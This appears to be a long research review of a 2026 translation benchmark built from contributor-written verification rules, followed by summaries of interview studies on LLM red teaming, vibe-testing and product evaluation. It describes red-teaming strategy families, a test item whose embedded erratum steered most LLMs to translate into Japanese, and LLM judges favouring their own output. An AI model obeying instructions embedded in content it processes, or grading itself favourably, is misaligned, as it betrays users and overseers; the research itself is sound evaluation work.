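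Each example in The Last Translation Benchmark comes with one or more written verification rules, which are pass-or-fail conditions for translations of that input. An LLM called the verifier checks each new translation against these rules.

### From a sentence to an accepted example

A contributor to the benchmark picks two languages, enters an input (text, an image, audio or video) and writes a translation of it. The platform displays translations by up to ten systems. The contributor looks for a mistake that the translations share and writes rules that would catch it. Gemini 3.1 Pro checks every translation against every rule. The contributor can submit the example only if their own translation passes all the rules and at most two of the systems' translations do.

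In the example of the nurses and the men's 100m record, three leading systems all wrote some version of *dvě nové sestry*, while the human translation begins *Dva noví zdravotníci*. Czech has different forms of "two" and "new" for men and women, so the systems got the gender wrong in three consecutive words. The human translation passes the rule for this example, and the three systems fail it. The rule is that the word for "nurse" should not be *sestra* or anything similar, because that implies women and these nurses are men.

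So far the example rests on one person's opinion, since the same contributor wrote the translation and the rule. Zouhar and colleagues therefore send each submission to another contributor who knows both languages. The reviewer checks that an expert translator with the same input could pass, and that the systems' errors are noticeable and significant. If either check fails, the reviewer returns the example with comments.

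A reviewer should have returned the tester's earlier sentence about nurses who start work on Monday, because nothing in it shows that the nurses are men. In a similar example from the guidelines, "We looked for a match" is too ambiguous to be a fair test unless the text also says that the speaker wanted to start a fire. Mentioning the men's record likewise makes it clear that the nurses are men.

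One reviewer is a fairly weak check, especially because reviewers come from the same pool as contributors, who earn co-authorship once ten of their examples are accepted. Zouhar and colleagues don't report how many submissions the reviewers returned.

Contributors made an average of ten translation attempts for each valid example, which suggests that defeating at least eight systems usually took persistence. It doesn't mean that one sentence in ten defeats the systems, because an attempt could be a small edit to the previous sentence as well as a new one. Including the unsuccessful attempts, an accepted example cost about 12 cents in model fees. The guidelines advise contributors who are stuck to take ideas from social media, messages and advertisements, much as all seven practitioners in the interview study took text from the internet. Contributors could also ask an LLM for ideas, but reviewers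 typically rejected examples that an LLM had written, because they were too generic or missed the main difficulty.

### What a good rule allows

A rule has to catch the error without failing translations that merely differ from the contributor's. In one Korean example, a shopkeeper addresses an elderly customer as *halmeoni*, literally "grandma". Most systems wrote "Grandma" in English, which makes the customer sound like a relative. The rule accepts "ma'am" or no form of address, and fails any translation that implies a family relationship.

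A rule that insisted on "ma'am" would have failed good translations, while the verifier would have had to work out what was unnatural about "Grandma" if the rule had asked only for a natural translation. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a similar problem in grading short answers. LLM judges that aren't shown a correct answer tend to give credit to wrong ones, and judges that are shown only a reference answer mark down correct answers that the reference leaves out. A verification rule helps by stating which differences matter.

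Under the guidelines, each rule should cover one issue, and examples have 1.9 rules on average, so a lot goes unchecked. Taken literally, the rule about the nurses would pass a Czech sentence about two new dentists. A translation that passes has therefore avoided the failures someone wrote rules for, but it could still be poor in other ways.

### What contributors sent in

The first version of the benchmark contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages, which 244 contributors submitted between May and the end of August 2026. Two linguists labelled some of them by type of difficulty, and an LLM then labelled the whole collection. Many examples have more than one label. These are some of the counts:

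| Difficulty | Examples |
|---|---|
| Metaphor | 1,082 |
| Cultural artifacts | 986 |
| Words with several meanings (polysemy) | 946 |
| Differences between varieties of a language | 699 |
| Slang | 453 |
| False friends | 295 |
| Internet culture | 152 |
| Mixed languages (code-mixing) | 35 |
| Rare words | 2 |

Each count depends on how many attempts contributors made as well as on how often they succeeded, so the counts are not a ranking of what systems do worst. Suppose contributors tried 1,000 metaphors and the systems failed on one in ten, while they tried only 20 mixed-language sentences and the systems failed on half. The benchmark would then contain 100 metaphors and ten mixed-language sentences, although the systems failed five times as often on the mixed-language ones. To work out failure rates, Zouhar and colleagues would also have to count the unsuccessful attempts in each category.

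The figure for rare words is particularly hard to interpret, because an obscure word may well have been counted as slang or a cultural artifact instead. The mix of languages also reflects who took part. Telugu appears in 299 examples, more than Chinese or Spanish.

The collection can show that difficulties exist, including some that few people would have thought to list. One contributor entered the Italian question *Come si dice formaggio in inglese?* Most systems produced "How do you say cheese in English?", which contains its own answer. The translation has to leave *formaggio* in Italian. The Italian sentence has no idioms or unusual words, and a tourist might ask it.

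### How leading systems scored

A system's score is the percentage of examples on which its translation passes every rule. The published results cover 911 text examples, which Zouhar and colleagues chose partly because they were the hardest. With Gemma 4 as the verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 34.4%, followed by GPT-5.6 Luna at 21.0%, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite at 18.2% and Kimi K3 at 17.9%. Google Translate scored 2.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score varied with the verifier, from 37.4% to 43.8% across the six that Zouhar and colleagues tried.

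These results predate the models released in autumn 2026, which may well do better. The only Claude models among the 29 systems are Sonnet 4.5, which scored 8.3%, and Haiku 4.5, both from 2025.

The procedure also keeps scores low. If at most two of the ten displayed systems may pass an example, the average score of those ten can hardly exceed 20%. Their average on the 911 examples was 10.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the verifier used during collection. Contributors would have had to search longer for examples that defeated better systems, but the ceiling would have been the same.

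The 19 systems that contributors never saw provide better evidence that the examples are hard. Nobody chose examples to make these systems fail, yet the highest score among them was GPT-5.6 Luna's 21.0%. The comparison is still imperfect, because many of the 19 are small or old, and Luna presumably shares some weaknesses with GPT-5.6 Sol, which contributors did see.

### Rules compared with generic judges

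The usual way to have an LLM evaluate a translation is to show it the source and the translation and ask for a score from 0 to 100. The table compares this method with the verification rules, using Gemma 4 for both, and with human scores on a smaller sample.

| Translation by | Passes all rules | Generic judge | People, without rules | People, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 99.1% | 78.3 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
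| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 83.3 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.7% | 83.1 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.2% | 80.0 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.0% | 84.8 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.7% | 77.3 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.9 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

All six LLMs used as generic judges rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations above the contributors' own. People rated the contributors' translations higher, even before seeing the rules. Quality estimation metrics did no better than the LLM judges. MetricX-QE, for example, gave the contributors' translations 78.9 and Google Translate's 82.8.

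Zouhar and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the judges' mistake. If an LLM doesn't work out from the men's record that the nurses are men, it will write *sestry* when translating and accept *sestry* when judging. The rule gives the verifier information that the translator lacked. Checking for a named error is much easier than spotting it unprompted, so a verifier can catch mistakes it would have made itself.

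The verifiers also agreed closely with people about which translations were better. The table's seven rows form 21 pairs, and each of the six verifiers ordered 20 of them as the human annotators did, a Kendall correlation of (20 − 1)/21, or 0.905. The one pair they ordered differently was Qwen 3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which people had scored almost equally. The generic judges' correlation averaged 0.349, which means they matched the annotators' order on about two-thirds of the pairs.

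Rules reduced self-preference, the tendency of an LLM to favour its own output. As a generic judge, Gemma 4 ranked its own translations third among the 29 systems, while the other five judges put them tenth or eleventh. As a verifier, it ranked them ninth, and the other verifiers put them ninth or tenth.

Rules don't remove the problem, however. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested LLM judges on objective criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contains commas or code passes a certain test. They divided the share of a judge's own failures that it wrongly passed by the same share for unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

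Most judges had a ratio above 1 on the code tests. GPT-5's was about 20, but 97% of its verdicts on code were correct, so the ratio describes fairly few mistakes. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most judges' ratios were not clearly different from 1. A majority vote among several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, which is a good reason to report results from more than one verifier.

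Verifiers can also be too strict. Every contributor's translation had to pass a check by Gemini 3.1 Pro before submission, yet Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rejected 10.0% of these translations and GPT-5.4 Mini rejected 8.7%.

Generic judges are not always this poor. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's translation scores correlated with native speakers' scores at 0.73 or higher in all five languages tested, and above 0.86 in French and Indonesian. Giving it a reference translation barely changed the agreement. Much of the difference probably comes from the examples. Contributors to the Last Translation Benchmark kept only inputs that most systems mistranslated, which are the inputs where an LLM judge is most likely to miss what the translator missed. On ordinary text, writing a rule for every sentence would take far more work and probably gain much less.

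### Noticing a difficulty and handling it

Zouhar and colleagues also showed the systems the rules before translation, and the average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. When the LLMs instead wrote their own rules for a text and translated it with those rules in view, the average reached only 12.9%.

One plausible interpretation is that systems can handle most of these difficulties but fail to detect them. A system that wrote *sestry* for the nurses may still be able to write about male health workers in Czech. If so, training it on more Czech vocabulary would do little good.

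The objection is that many rules contain the answer as well as the difficulty. In an example that depends on the meaning of *babka*, the rule is to translate the word as a pastry. The rule about the nurses specifies that they are men, so a system given that rule no longer has to find and interpret the clue to their gender in the sentence. Other rules reveal much less. If the rule is to use a creative pun, the system still has to come up with one.

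The verifier graded the translations against the same rules that the systems had just read, so a system might have satisfied the wording of a rule without translating any better. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the other scores rose too. The average score from generic judges, who saw no rules, rose from 68.5 to 86.0. Overlap with the contributors' translations, measured in short sequences of letters, rose from 50.0 to 64.2, although a rule that supplies the right word would raise this figure by itself.

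The result for self-written rules doesn't settle the matter either. An LLM could write a bad rule about *babka* because it doesn't know what the word means in that sentence, or because it doesn't realise that a translator could get it wrong. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the small gain to the extra reasoning that writing rules involves.

A hint halfway between no rule and the full rule would better separate noticing that gender matters from inferring what it is. A researcher could tell the system to pay attention to the nurses' gender without saying what it is. If the system then chose a masculine word, its earlier mistake was only a failure to notice the question. If it still wrote *sestry*, it had failed to draw the inference. Without such an experiment, 89.8% is better understood as a measure of what systems can do once someone has found the difficulty and often solved it for them.

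### Did the rules reveal errors or steer the annotators?

The human scores in the table come from 22 annotators, each fluent in both languages of the examples they judged. They covered 317 examples in 19 language pairs. They used a form of Error Span Annotation that shows several translations of the same source together, first without the rules and then with the rules at the top.

Without the rules, the contributors' translations scored 81.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's scored 77.0, a gap of 4.4 points. With the rules, the contributors' score rose by 9.4 points, every machine system's score fell by between 8.9 and 13.4, and the gap grew to 22.7.

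The rules may have shown the annotators errors they had missed. Someone who reads a fluent Czech sentence about two nurses and a world record could easily overlook the word "men's". If so, the scores with rules are more accurate, and the gap without them was small because serious errors are easy to miss in fluent text.

But the same people gave the second set of scores, just after reading a statement of what counts as wrong. The person who wrote that statement had also written the human translation, so the translation complied with it. An annotator who thought the issue minor might still have deducted points because the statement was on the screen. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that annotators and contributors may disagree about how much a difficulty matters.

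The rise in the contributors' scores is harder to explain by the discovery of missed errors, because a rule can draw attention to faults in a machine translation but cannot remove any from a human one. Some annotators may have first marked a correct phrase as an error, perhaps because they thought *zdravotníci* too loose for "nurses", and changed their minds after reading the rule's explanation. Others may just have given a higher score to the translation that passed.

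The annotators' marks could help decide between these explanations. If people marked a word in the second round that they had left alone in the first, the rule probably helped them notice an error. If they changed a minor error to a major one, the rule changed how serious they thought it was. Researchers could also give a separate group rules about something trivial and see whether the scores still moved. Zouhar and colleagues report neither comparison.

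The annotators put the contributors and the six systems in the same order whether or not they had read the rules, so the rules did not produce the ranking. This supports using the benchmark to judge which system did better, but the size of the human lead depends heavily on whether the annotators have read the rules.

### English, transfer and puzzles

The system translates into English in 73% of the examples and from English into another language in 14%. This affects what the benchmark can find, because translation into English mostly tests whether the system understood the source, while an error like *sestry* can only occur in a target language that marks gender.

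Zouhar and colleagues tried to widen coverage by moving 100 examples into five new target languages. An LLM adapted the rules and wrote the new reference translations. Of the results, 48% passed automatic checks, and reviewers accepted 64.1% of those, or about 31% of the total.

Examples with a difficult source were the easiest to reuse with other target languages. In one, a Hindi speaker calls the gap between two options *unnees bees ka phark*, literally "a difference of nineteen and twenty", meaning that it is negligible. Llama 4 Maverick's English translation gave a difference of "19-20 thousand", and its Czech translation also kept the numbers. The sentence about the nurses would not work as a test of translation into Chinese or Farsi, because those languages have no grammatical gender.

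Some examples are more like puzzles than anything a user would want translated. In one, the system must translate "Thr r nl 4 lft" into German, also without vowels. In another, it must translate an English text into French, but the text opens with a bracketed erratum saying that the target language should be Japanese. Most LLMs wrote Japanese, while Google Translate correctly translated the whole text, including the erratum, into French.

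Zouhar and colleagues attribute such inputs to the game-like setting, but the second one could also occur in real use, since a web page or email can contain text that looks like an instruction. Only 118 of the 3,456 examples are labeled as deliberately confusing. The released data includes these labels, so anyone who considers the examples unfair can leave them out and recalculate the scores.

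## How people test general language models

A translation tester can always compare the output with the source. Someone testing a general LLM may ask for a poem, code or something the model should refuse, and what counts as a failure depends on the request. Habits that suit translation testing may therefore not suit other testing. Four studies of people who test LLMs give some idea of how far they share the habits of the seven translation practitioners.

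### Who the testers were

Much of the research is about red teaming, or deliberate, non-malicious attempts to make a model produce output its makers do not want. The name comes from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. The term is still loosely defined for LLMs, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on the scope of red teaming, how to structure it or how to assess it.

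Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who red-teamed LLMs. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT had made LLMs easy for anyone to try. They approached the people most active in online discussions of red-teaming and asked each for more names. The participants included professors, an artist, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. A few red-teamed for a living, but most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun.

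The researchers recorded every interview, 1,603 minutes in total, and asked participants to share their screens and demonstrate an attack. This makes their evidence much easier to check than the evidence from the unrecorded translation interviews. But Inie and colleagues deliberately give few counts and mostly write "some" or "many", because they consider one person doing something enough to show that people can do it that way.

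For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of inputs meant to provoke harmful output. They invited 76 people, starting with those whose work was most visible. All 22 participants had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. To discourage idealised accounts, the interviewers read each participant's published work beforehand and asked about it. The study is better evidence of how people build these datasets than of how they choose the next prompt to try.

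Most people who test an LLM want to know whether it is any good for their own purposes, rather than to break it. They find out by using it, a practice now widely called vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, of whom 82% said they had vibe-tested a model and another 14% weren't sure. These figures can't be generalized to the public. The researchers recruited through social media, and people who vibe-test are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. In addition, 92% of the respondents used AI tools daily, and nearly half called themselves AI experts.

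The last group builds products on LLMs that other companies trained. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people in this group between February and May 2025. The interviewees included designers, engineers and marketing staff, and their products ranged from a system for clinical notes to a creative writing assistant.

### Borrowed ideas and everyday tasks

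Red teamers got many of their ideas from one another. One participant described the scene as perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter, trading ideas as performers do in improvised comedy. A professional on one company's red team said they had started from an academic framework for attacking models, then started over on the next systems and did what Twitter users were doing.

Red teamers try attacks that worked for other people for much the same reason that translation testers try idioms, because these inputs have caused failures before. The main difference is that attacks stop being useful sooner. Idioms have been hard for machine translation for decades, but red teamers saw approaches stop working from one week to the next, because model developers also read the posts where attacks are shared and fix what they find there.

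Inie and colleagues separate specific techniques, which date quickly, from broader strategies, which last longer. They sort the strategies into five families: changing the language of a request, persuasion, imagined worlds, fiction and role play, and assorted tricks they call stratagems. Their study covers what people tried in one winter, and many of the techniques had stopped working on popular models by the time the paper appeared.

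One participant, P09, worked more systematically, listing 10 or 20 approaches along one side of a spreadsheet and sensitive attributes, such as age, ethnicity and body type, along the other, then testing the combinations. The method closely resembles the CheckList grid and, like it, shows which areas haven't been tested.

Ten of the 22 dataset makers started from somebody else's collection, some because little else existed at the time and others because using the same data allowed a fair comparison with earlier work. They also inherited earlier decisions about what counts as harm. P20 found that a dataset of more than 100 harmful actions was largely the same actions reworded. P7 removed 100 copyright-related prompts from another dataset because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them.

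Those who gathered new data still had to choose categories. P13 fixed 22 categories before testing began, while P21 collected real conversations and then sorted them into six types. Makers of translation tests face the same choice between a list of known difficulties and an open call for examples. Sorting afterwards allows for unexpected findings but relies more on the judgement of whoever does the sorting.

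In a survey of everyday testers by Itzhak and colleagues, 73.5% of those who answered said they try tasks from their own work, and 65.3% compare the output of several models. About half improvise their prompts each time. Only 10.2% have a consistent set of prompts, and 18.4% have a "golden prompt", one test they always use to judge a new model quickly.

When testers use tasks from their own work, any failure they find matters to at least one person. But they find weaknesses less efficiently this way, because they didn't choose the tasks for being hard. Improvising tasks also makes it difficult to compare models over time. If someone tests one model with a spreadsheet formula in March and another with a cover letter in June, the difference in quality may come from the tasks.

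### Trial and error without a stopping rule

Once they had an idea, red teamers varied it and watched what happened. P07 described a "trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. P14 relied on quick intuitive judgements about which technique would work. This seems much like how translation practitioners used intuition to decide which part of an input had caused an error. Inie and colleagues don't report how many people kept varying one input, or whether a partial success usually prompted them to continue.

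Most participants who weren't professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a day if they planned to write about it. These estimates are hard to compare with the translation figures, which count inputs rather than time. In Park and colleagues' study of a shopping assistant, students working without help sent about 3.5 inputs in 12 minutes. At that rate, they would send about four inputs in 15 minutes and about 70 in a four-hour afternoon. The tasks and people differed, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that some red teamers try many more inputs than the ten at which the most patient translation practitioners gave up.

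The two groups also described different kinds of stopping. The translation practitioners said when they would drop a direction that had produced no errors. The red teamers had no clear stopping rule and finished when the output was "good enough", which is how a successful search ends. The study has little information on when they gave up on an unsuccessful one.

When an interviewer asked P23 whether any model could be provoked into misbehaving, P23 said yes and could not recall a failed attempt. P23 may have been right about the models of 2022. But most participants had no structured way of recording their prompts or the results, and several thought they should have one. P01 described a "jumbled mess" of notes and documents. People who keep trying until they succeed, and who don't write down the attempts they abandon, will tend to remember their successes, which affects how much weight to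 give their confidence.

Much of the community's shared knowledge consisted of screenshots, which have the same weakness. A screenshot shows the output somebody chose to post, but not the earlier attempts. Running an input again gives more information, though people can misread the result. P16 had seen people regenerate a response 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and conclude that the model was "12% toxic", although the figure applies only to that one input.

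### Red teaming as a search problem

Of the 22 dataset makers, 20 thought of red teaming as a search through all the inputs that a model could receive. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible inputs that are 20 tokens long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try them all.

People who see the problem this way want a search that succeeds often and finds many different failures. They measure how often it succeeds with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted output. Four participants pointed out that a large collection of prompts can still be redundant, because many may differ by only a few words. Translation testers have the same problem when they collect ten versions of one fault. P22 added that efficiency matters, since every query to a commercial model costs money.

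The other two participants, P16 and P21, thought of red teaming as classification, in which the task is to recognise unwanted content such as hate speech or self-contradiction. They used measures such as the F1 score to compare a system's decisions with labels that people had assigned in advance. F1 is high only if the system catches most of the bad content and is usually right when it flags something.

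Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the split to participants' training. They trace the search view to reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards) and the classification view to language processing. Their sample fits this explanation poorly, because fourteen participants described themselves as specialists in language models or language processing, and only four named machine learning or reinforcement learning. Most of the language specialists must therefore have held the search view. A simpler explanation is that people who study attacks think about how to find them, whatever they studied first.

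The two views also depend on each other. To recognise when a search has succeeded, the people running it have to decide what counts as harmful. A program that explores millions of inputs will still miss a new kind of harm if its classifier can't detect it.

### Single messages and mixed languages

Nineteen of the 22 dataset makers worked on single-turn tests, in which the model receives one message and the tester judges one reply. The other three studied conversations of several turns. The 19 may still have modified their inputs, because a tester can read the reply, rewrite the message and send it in a new conversation, which counts as another single-turn test.

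Single-turn tests are easier to repeat and to score, but they miss failures that develop over a conversation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite work by Singhania and colleagues that found certain LLMs were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English. This is usually less of a concern for translation testers, because a translation service normally treats each text separately. But when an LLM translates in a chat window, earlier messages could affect the result.

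P22 thought mixed-language text made an especially good test, because a model may be safe with input in one language and fail when the text switches between several. Four of the seven translation practitioners also tried mixed or wrong-language input, though they were looking for hallucinations, not harmful replies. P22's view is one person's opinion, and the interview included no measurements. Mixed-language text still seems worth testing, because *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that most testing takes place only in English.

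A model's replies to even a simple question can differ in quality between languages. P18 asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would affect eyesight. The English reply was harsh and sarcastic, and warned that blindness was inevitable. The Chinese reply dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Someone who tested only one language would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

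In the survey of everyday testers, 44.9% said they give vague or incomplete instructions to see how a model responds, and 38.8% said they rerun the same prompt to check whether the answer is stable. The questionnaire didn't offer malformed or mixed-language text as an option, so it didn't measure how many people try either.

### Deciding whether the output is a failure

A tester who knows Czech and English can usually say what is wrong with a translation, but red teamers often found it much harder to say whether an attack had worked. P7 and P19 couldn't decide whether a model that produced Ed Sheeran's lyrics on request had violated copyright. P17 was unsure whether to treat prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he did his research. Sometimes a single reply contained both a pass and a failure, because the model began with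 a refusal and then gave a harmful answer.

P10 noted that a model may respond to a request for weapon-making instructions with something fictional or useless. One tester could count this as a failure because the model complied, while another would count it only if the instructions worked. Their attack success rates would then differ even if they ran identical tests.

Eight of the 22 used some human checking. The others had practical reasons to rely on programs. P3, for example, had run a competition that produced more than two million chats. But searching for forbidden words produced many wrong verdicts, and P10 complained that LLM judges could score the same prompt differently on different occasions. P9's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models because testing for harmful output had involved generating it.

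When asked what matters most in a response, 91.8% of everyday testers chose correctness, 59.2% clarity and 40.8% how well it fits their own work. These answers don't entirely match what they say they test. For example, 44.9% try vague instructions, but only 18.4% chose the ability to resolve ambiguity, and 38.8% rerun prompts, but 20.4% chose stability. People may take these tests as a sign of general quality, or they may just enjoy them.

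Whether something is a failure can also depend on who judges it. P7 in the study of product teams described sessions in which an LLM did something only roughly related to the user's request. The engineers called it a bug, but the user was delighted and said it had done exactly what they wanted.

### An attempt to formalise vibe-testing

Itzhak and colleagues wanted to turn vibe-testing into a repeatable procedure. Besides the survey, they collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used LLMs to pick out the individual tests, then checked these by hand. They define vibe-testing as a practice in which people adapt both what they test and how they judge the output. The 40 comparisons are weak support for this definition, because the researchers selected only reports that contained a concrete test and a subjective judgement.

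They then built a program with three steps. First, an LLM turns a short description of a user into a list of preferences. It then rewrites standard programming problems as that user might phrase them, without changing the task. Finally, LLM judges compare two models' answers from the user's point of view. If only one answer contains correct code, that answer wins. Otherwise, the judges compare the answers on seven qualities, and the program weights each quality by its importance to that user.

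The researchers invented four users and ran the program on 100 problems from a set called MBPP+. In one comparison, GPT-5.1 competed with GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won:

| Invented user | Original problem | Reworded without personal detail | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
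| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Rewriting the problems to fit the user reversed the result for the beginner and the intermediate learner. Rewording them without adding personal detail changed almost nothing, so the reversal doesn't come from rewording alone. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 tends to answer a bare problem briefly, while GPT-OSS-20B explains like a tutor. GPT-5.1 seems to explain more when the user mentions being a beginner.

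In the first column, all four users had the same original problems, yet GPT-5.1 won 3% of the comparisons for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer, a difference that an average over all users would have hidden. The difference must come almost entirely from how the judges applied each user's preferences. For example, the beginner gave a human-like manner a weight of 5, while the developer gave it 1.

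The results depend on whether LLM judges can stand in for people. Two of the three judges were GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, the models being compared, so self-preference may have affected the verdicts. Six graduate students checked a small sample, and on the original problems they agreed with the judges 89% of the time. But the sample contained only comparisons on which at least two of the judges had agreed, which probably made the students more likely to agree with them. Agreement was low on the rewritten problems, which produced the reversal, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. The study therefore shows that the judges' preferences change with the user's description, but not that a real beginner would prefer GPT-5.1.

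The program also writes all its prompts in advance and never adapts them to a model's answers. A person who got a confusing explanation would probably ask a second question about the confusing part. Following up on answers in this way is what this kind of testing has most in common with a search for failures.

### From a vibe check to a repair

Twelve of the 19 product practitioners began with informal "vibe checks", and one called them "irreplaceable". By the researchers' count, only three could describe at all clearly what they did. The word "intuition" in the translation interviews is similarly unexplained.

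Some of those who could explain had turned their impressions into something more formal:

- P17 tried prompts by hand to learn what to look for in the responses. He then generated many more with different models and settings, and put them in a spreadsheet for users to rate.
- P9 noted what he liked and disliked about the outputs until he had a list of qualities, which he used as criteria for later checks.
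- P19, who was building a writing assistant, ran similar prompts for different fictional characters, considered how each line would sound aloud and gave it a mark out of ten.

In each case, the informal check supplied the criteria for the formal one. This order is sensible because a team can't write a scoring guide for faults it has never seen. But if the first person to check doesn't notice a fault, the team may never score it.

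Finding a fault often didn't lead to fixing it. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap, and it affected 17 of the 19. Sometimes the feedback was too general. When a young Black woman told P14's team that their chatbot seemed patronising, they accepted the criticism but didn't know whether to change the chatbot's persona, its tone or the length of its replies. A score can be just as unhelpful. P18 observed that a team will find it very hard to improve if it scores 4.6 out of ten without knowing why.

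The other difficulty is that an LLM product has many parts. It may search a collection of documents, rank the results and add instructions before calling the model. P8 described a fault that might come from a combination of six components. If any of the six could be responsible, alone or together with others, there are 63 possible explanations.

Van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to change one thing at a time, measure the effect and record whether they kept the change. The same method helps translation testers isolate a cause. It works best when a single component is at fault. If a fault needs two repairs at once, changing one thing at a time may not reveal it, and the team may wrongly conclude that none of the components is at fault.

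Testing a change only once is unreliable because results vary randomly. P14 described a system that worked "two times in five". If a team makes a change that has no effect and then tries the system once, it has a 40% chance of seeing a success and believing the change helped. Five successes in a row would be much more convincing, because a system that still worked only two times in five would produce them about 1% of the time.

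Some failures to act had nothing to do with diagnosis, and a better test would not have helped much. P15 asked what her team would do if answers scored 0.5 for groundedness, meaning how well they stuck to the source documents. The best answer she got was that they would monitor trends. P8 had seen teams release a product with known faults because the findings arrived too late. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China and likewise blamed organisational resistance and inertia for making the work less effective.

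Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models, not a stopgap until better metrics arrive. Their interviews support the claim that practitioners depend on such checks and find many standard metrics unhelpful. The interviews don't show how many faults the checks catch, because the study relied on what practitioners said about their work and didn't compare teams that used vibe checks with teams that didn't.

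### Which habits the groups share

Translation testers work most like red teamers. Both usually start from something they expect to cause trouble, try variations on it and trust their intuition about what to change. This similarity makes it less likely that the habits reported by Zouhar and colleagues are peculiar to seven people in one field. Everyday testers have a different aim and mostly start with work they want done.

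The comparison has large gaps because each group of researchers asked different questions. Where the table shows no evidence, testers may well have the habit, but nobody asked them about it or reported the answer. The percentages come from the vibe-testing survey and don't include the product teams.

| | Translation testers | Red teamers | Everyday testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Text known to be hard, or text from the internet that they edit | Ideas from other red teamers; existing or new datasets | Tasks from their own work (73.5%) |
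| Modification | Six of seven change the input after a minor error | Variations by trial and error; no count | No evidence on whether they build on small errors |
| Unusual input | Six of seven try malformed or mixed-language text | Some use computer code or unusual wording; one recommends mixed-language text | Vague instructions (44.9%); no evidence on malformed or mixed-language text |
| Stopping | Six give up after between one and ten inputs without an error | They stop when the output is "good enough"; no evidence on when they give up | No evidence |
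| Judging | No evidence on how they decide what counts as an error | Success rates, LLM judges and, for eight of 22 dataset makers, human checks | Correctness (91.8%), clarity (59.2%) and fit with their work (40.8%) |

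## Programs that imitate the human search

Several of the translation testers' habits are simple enough for a program to copy. MT-breaker, whose design drew on the seven interviews, starts from an existing text and repeatedly rewrites it in response to a translation system's output. It records every version, so readers can follow its search much more closely than the practitioners' searches.

### How MT-breaker works

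A run of the program, as Zouhar and colleagues designed it, goes as follows:

1. The translation system under test translates a short existing text, the seed.
2. An LLM receives the seed and its translation, and rewrites the seed to make it harder to translate.
3. The system translates the new version.
4. The LLM receives all the versions and translations so far and rewrites the text again. This continues for ten rounds.
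5. Quality estimation scores every translation, and the program returns the source whose translation scored worst.

In symbols, *s*₀ is the seed, *s_i* is the version from round *i*, and *t_i* is its translation:

$$s_i = \mathrm{LLM}(s_0, t_0, \ldots, s_{i-1}, t_{i-1}) \qquad s^{*} = \underset{s_i}{\arg\min}\ \mathrm{QE}(s_i, t_i)$$

The final text *s*\* can come from any round. The seed is also a candidate, so the program returns it unchanged if no rewrite scores lower.

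The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rewriting LLM. The quality score was the average of two scores from 0 to 100, one from a Gemini model acting as a judge and one from MetricX, a model that predicts human ratings. In a second version of the program, called seedless, the LLM writes the first text itself.

### One seed over ten rounds

One of the seeds is a remark that seems to come from someone learning to fly: "Going back up tomorrow and we're doing stalls and slow flight." In a run from English into Czech, MT-breaker changed the list of exercises at the end:

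| Round | Exercises in the sentence | LLM judge | MetricX | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | stalls and slow flight | 65 | 72 | 68.5 |
| 1 | stalls and spins, and then slow flight | 45 | 79 | 62 |
| 2 | stalls and spins, and then some slow flight | 45 | 78 | 61.5 |
| 3 | stalls and spins, and then some unusual attitudes | 40 | 63 | 51.5 |
| 4 | the same, ending "unusual attitude recoveries" | 65 | 74 | 69.5 |
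| 5 | the same, ending "unusual attitude recovery" | 45 | 66 | 55.5 |
| 6 to 10 | the same, ending "unusual attitude recovery maneuvers" | 48 to 70 | 62 to 73 | 55 to 71.5 |

The program returned the version from round 3. The translation of the seed already contained an error, with "stalls" rendered as *pádové rychlosti* ("stalling speeds"). The LLM kept the stalls and added spins, which became *výkruty*, a word that normally means "rolls". It then added "unusual attitudes", a pilot's term for an aircraft at an abnormal angle. The program built on a small error, as most of the practitioners did, and added difficulty rather than isolating a cause.

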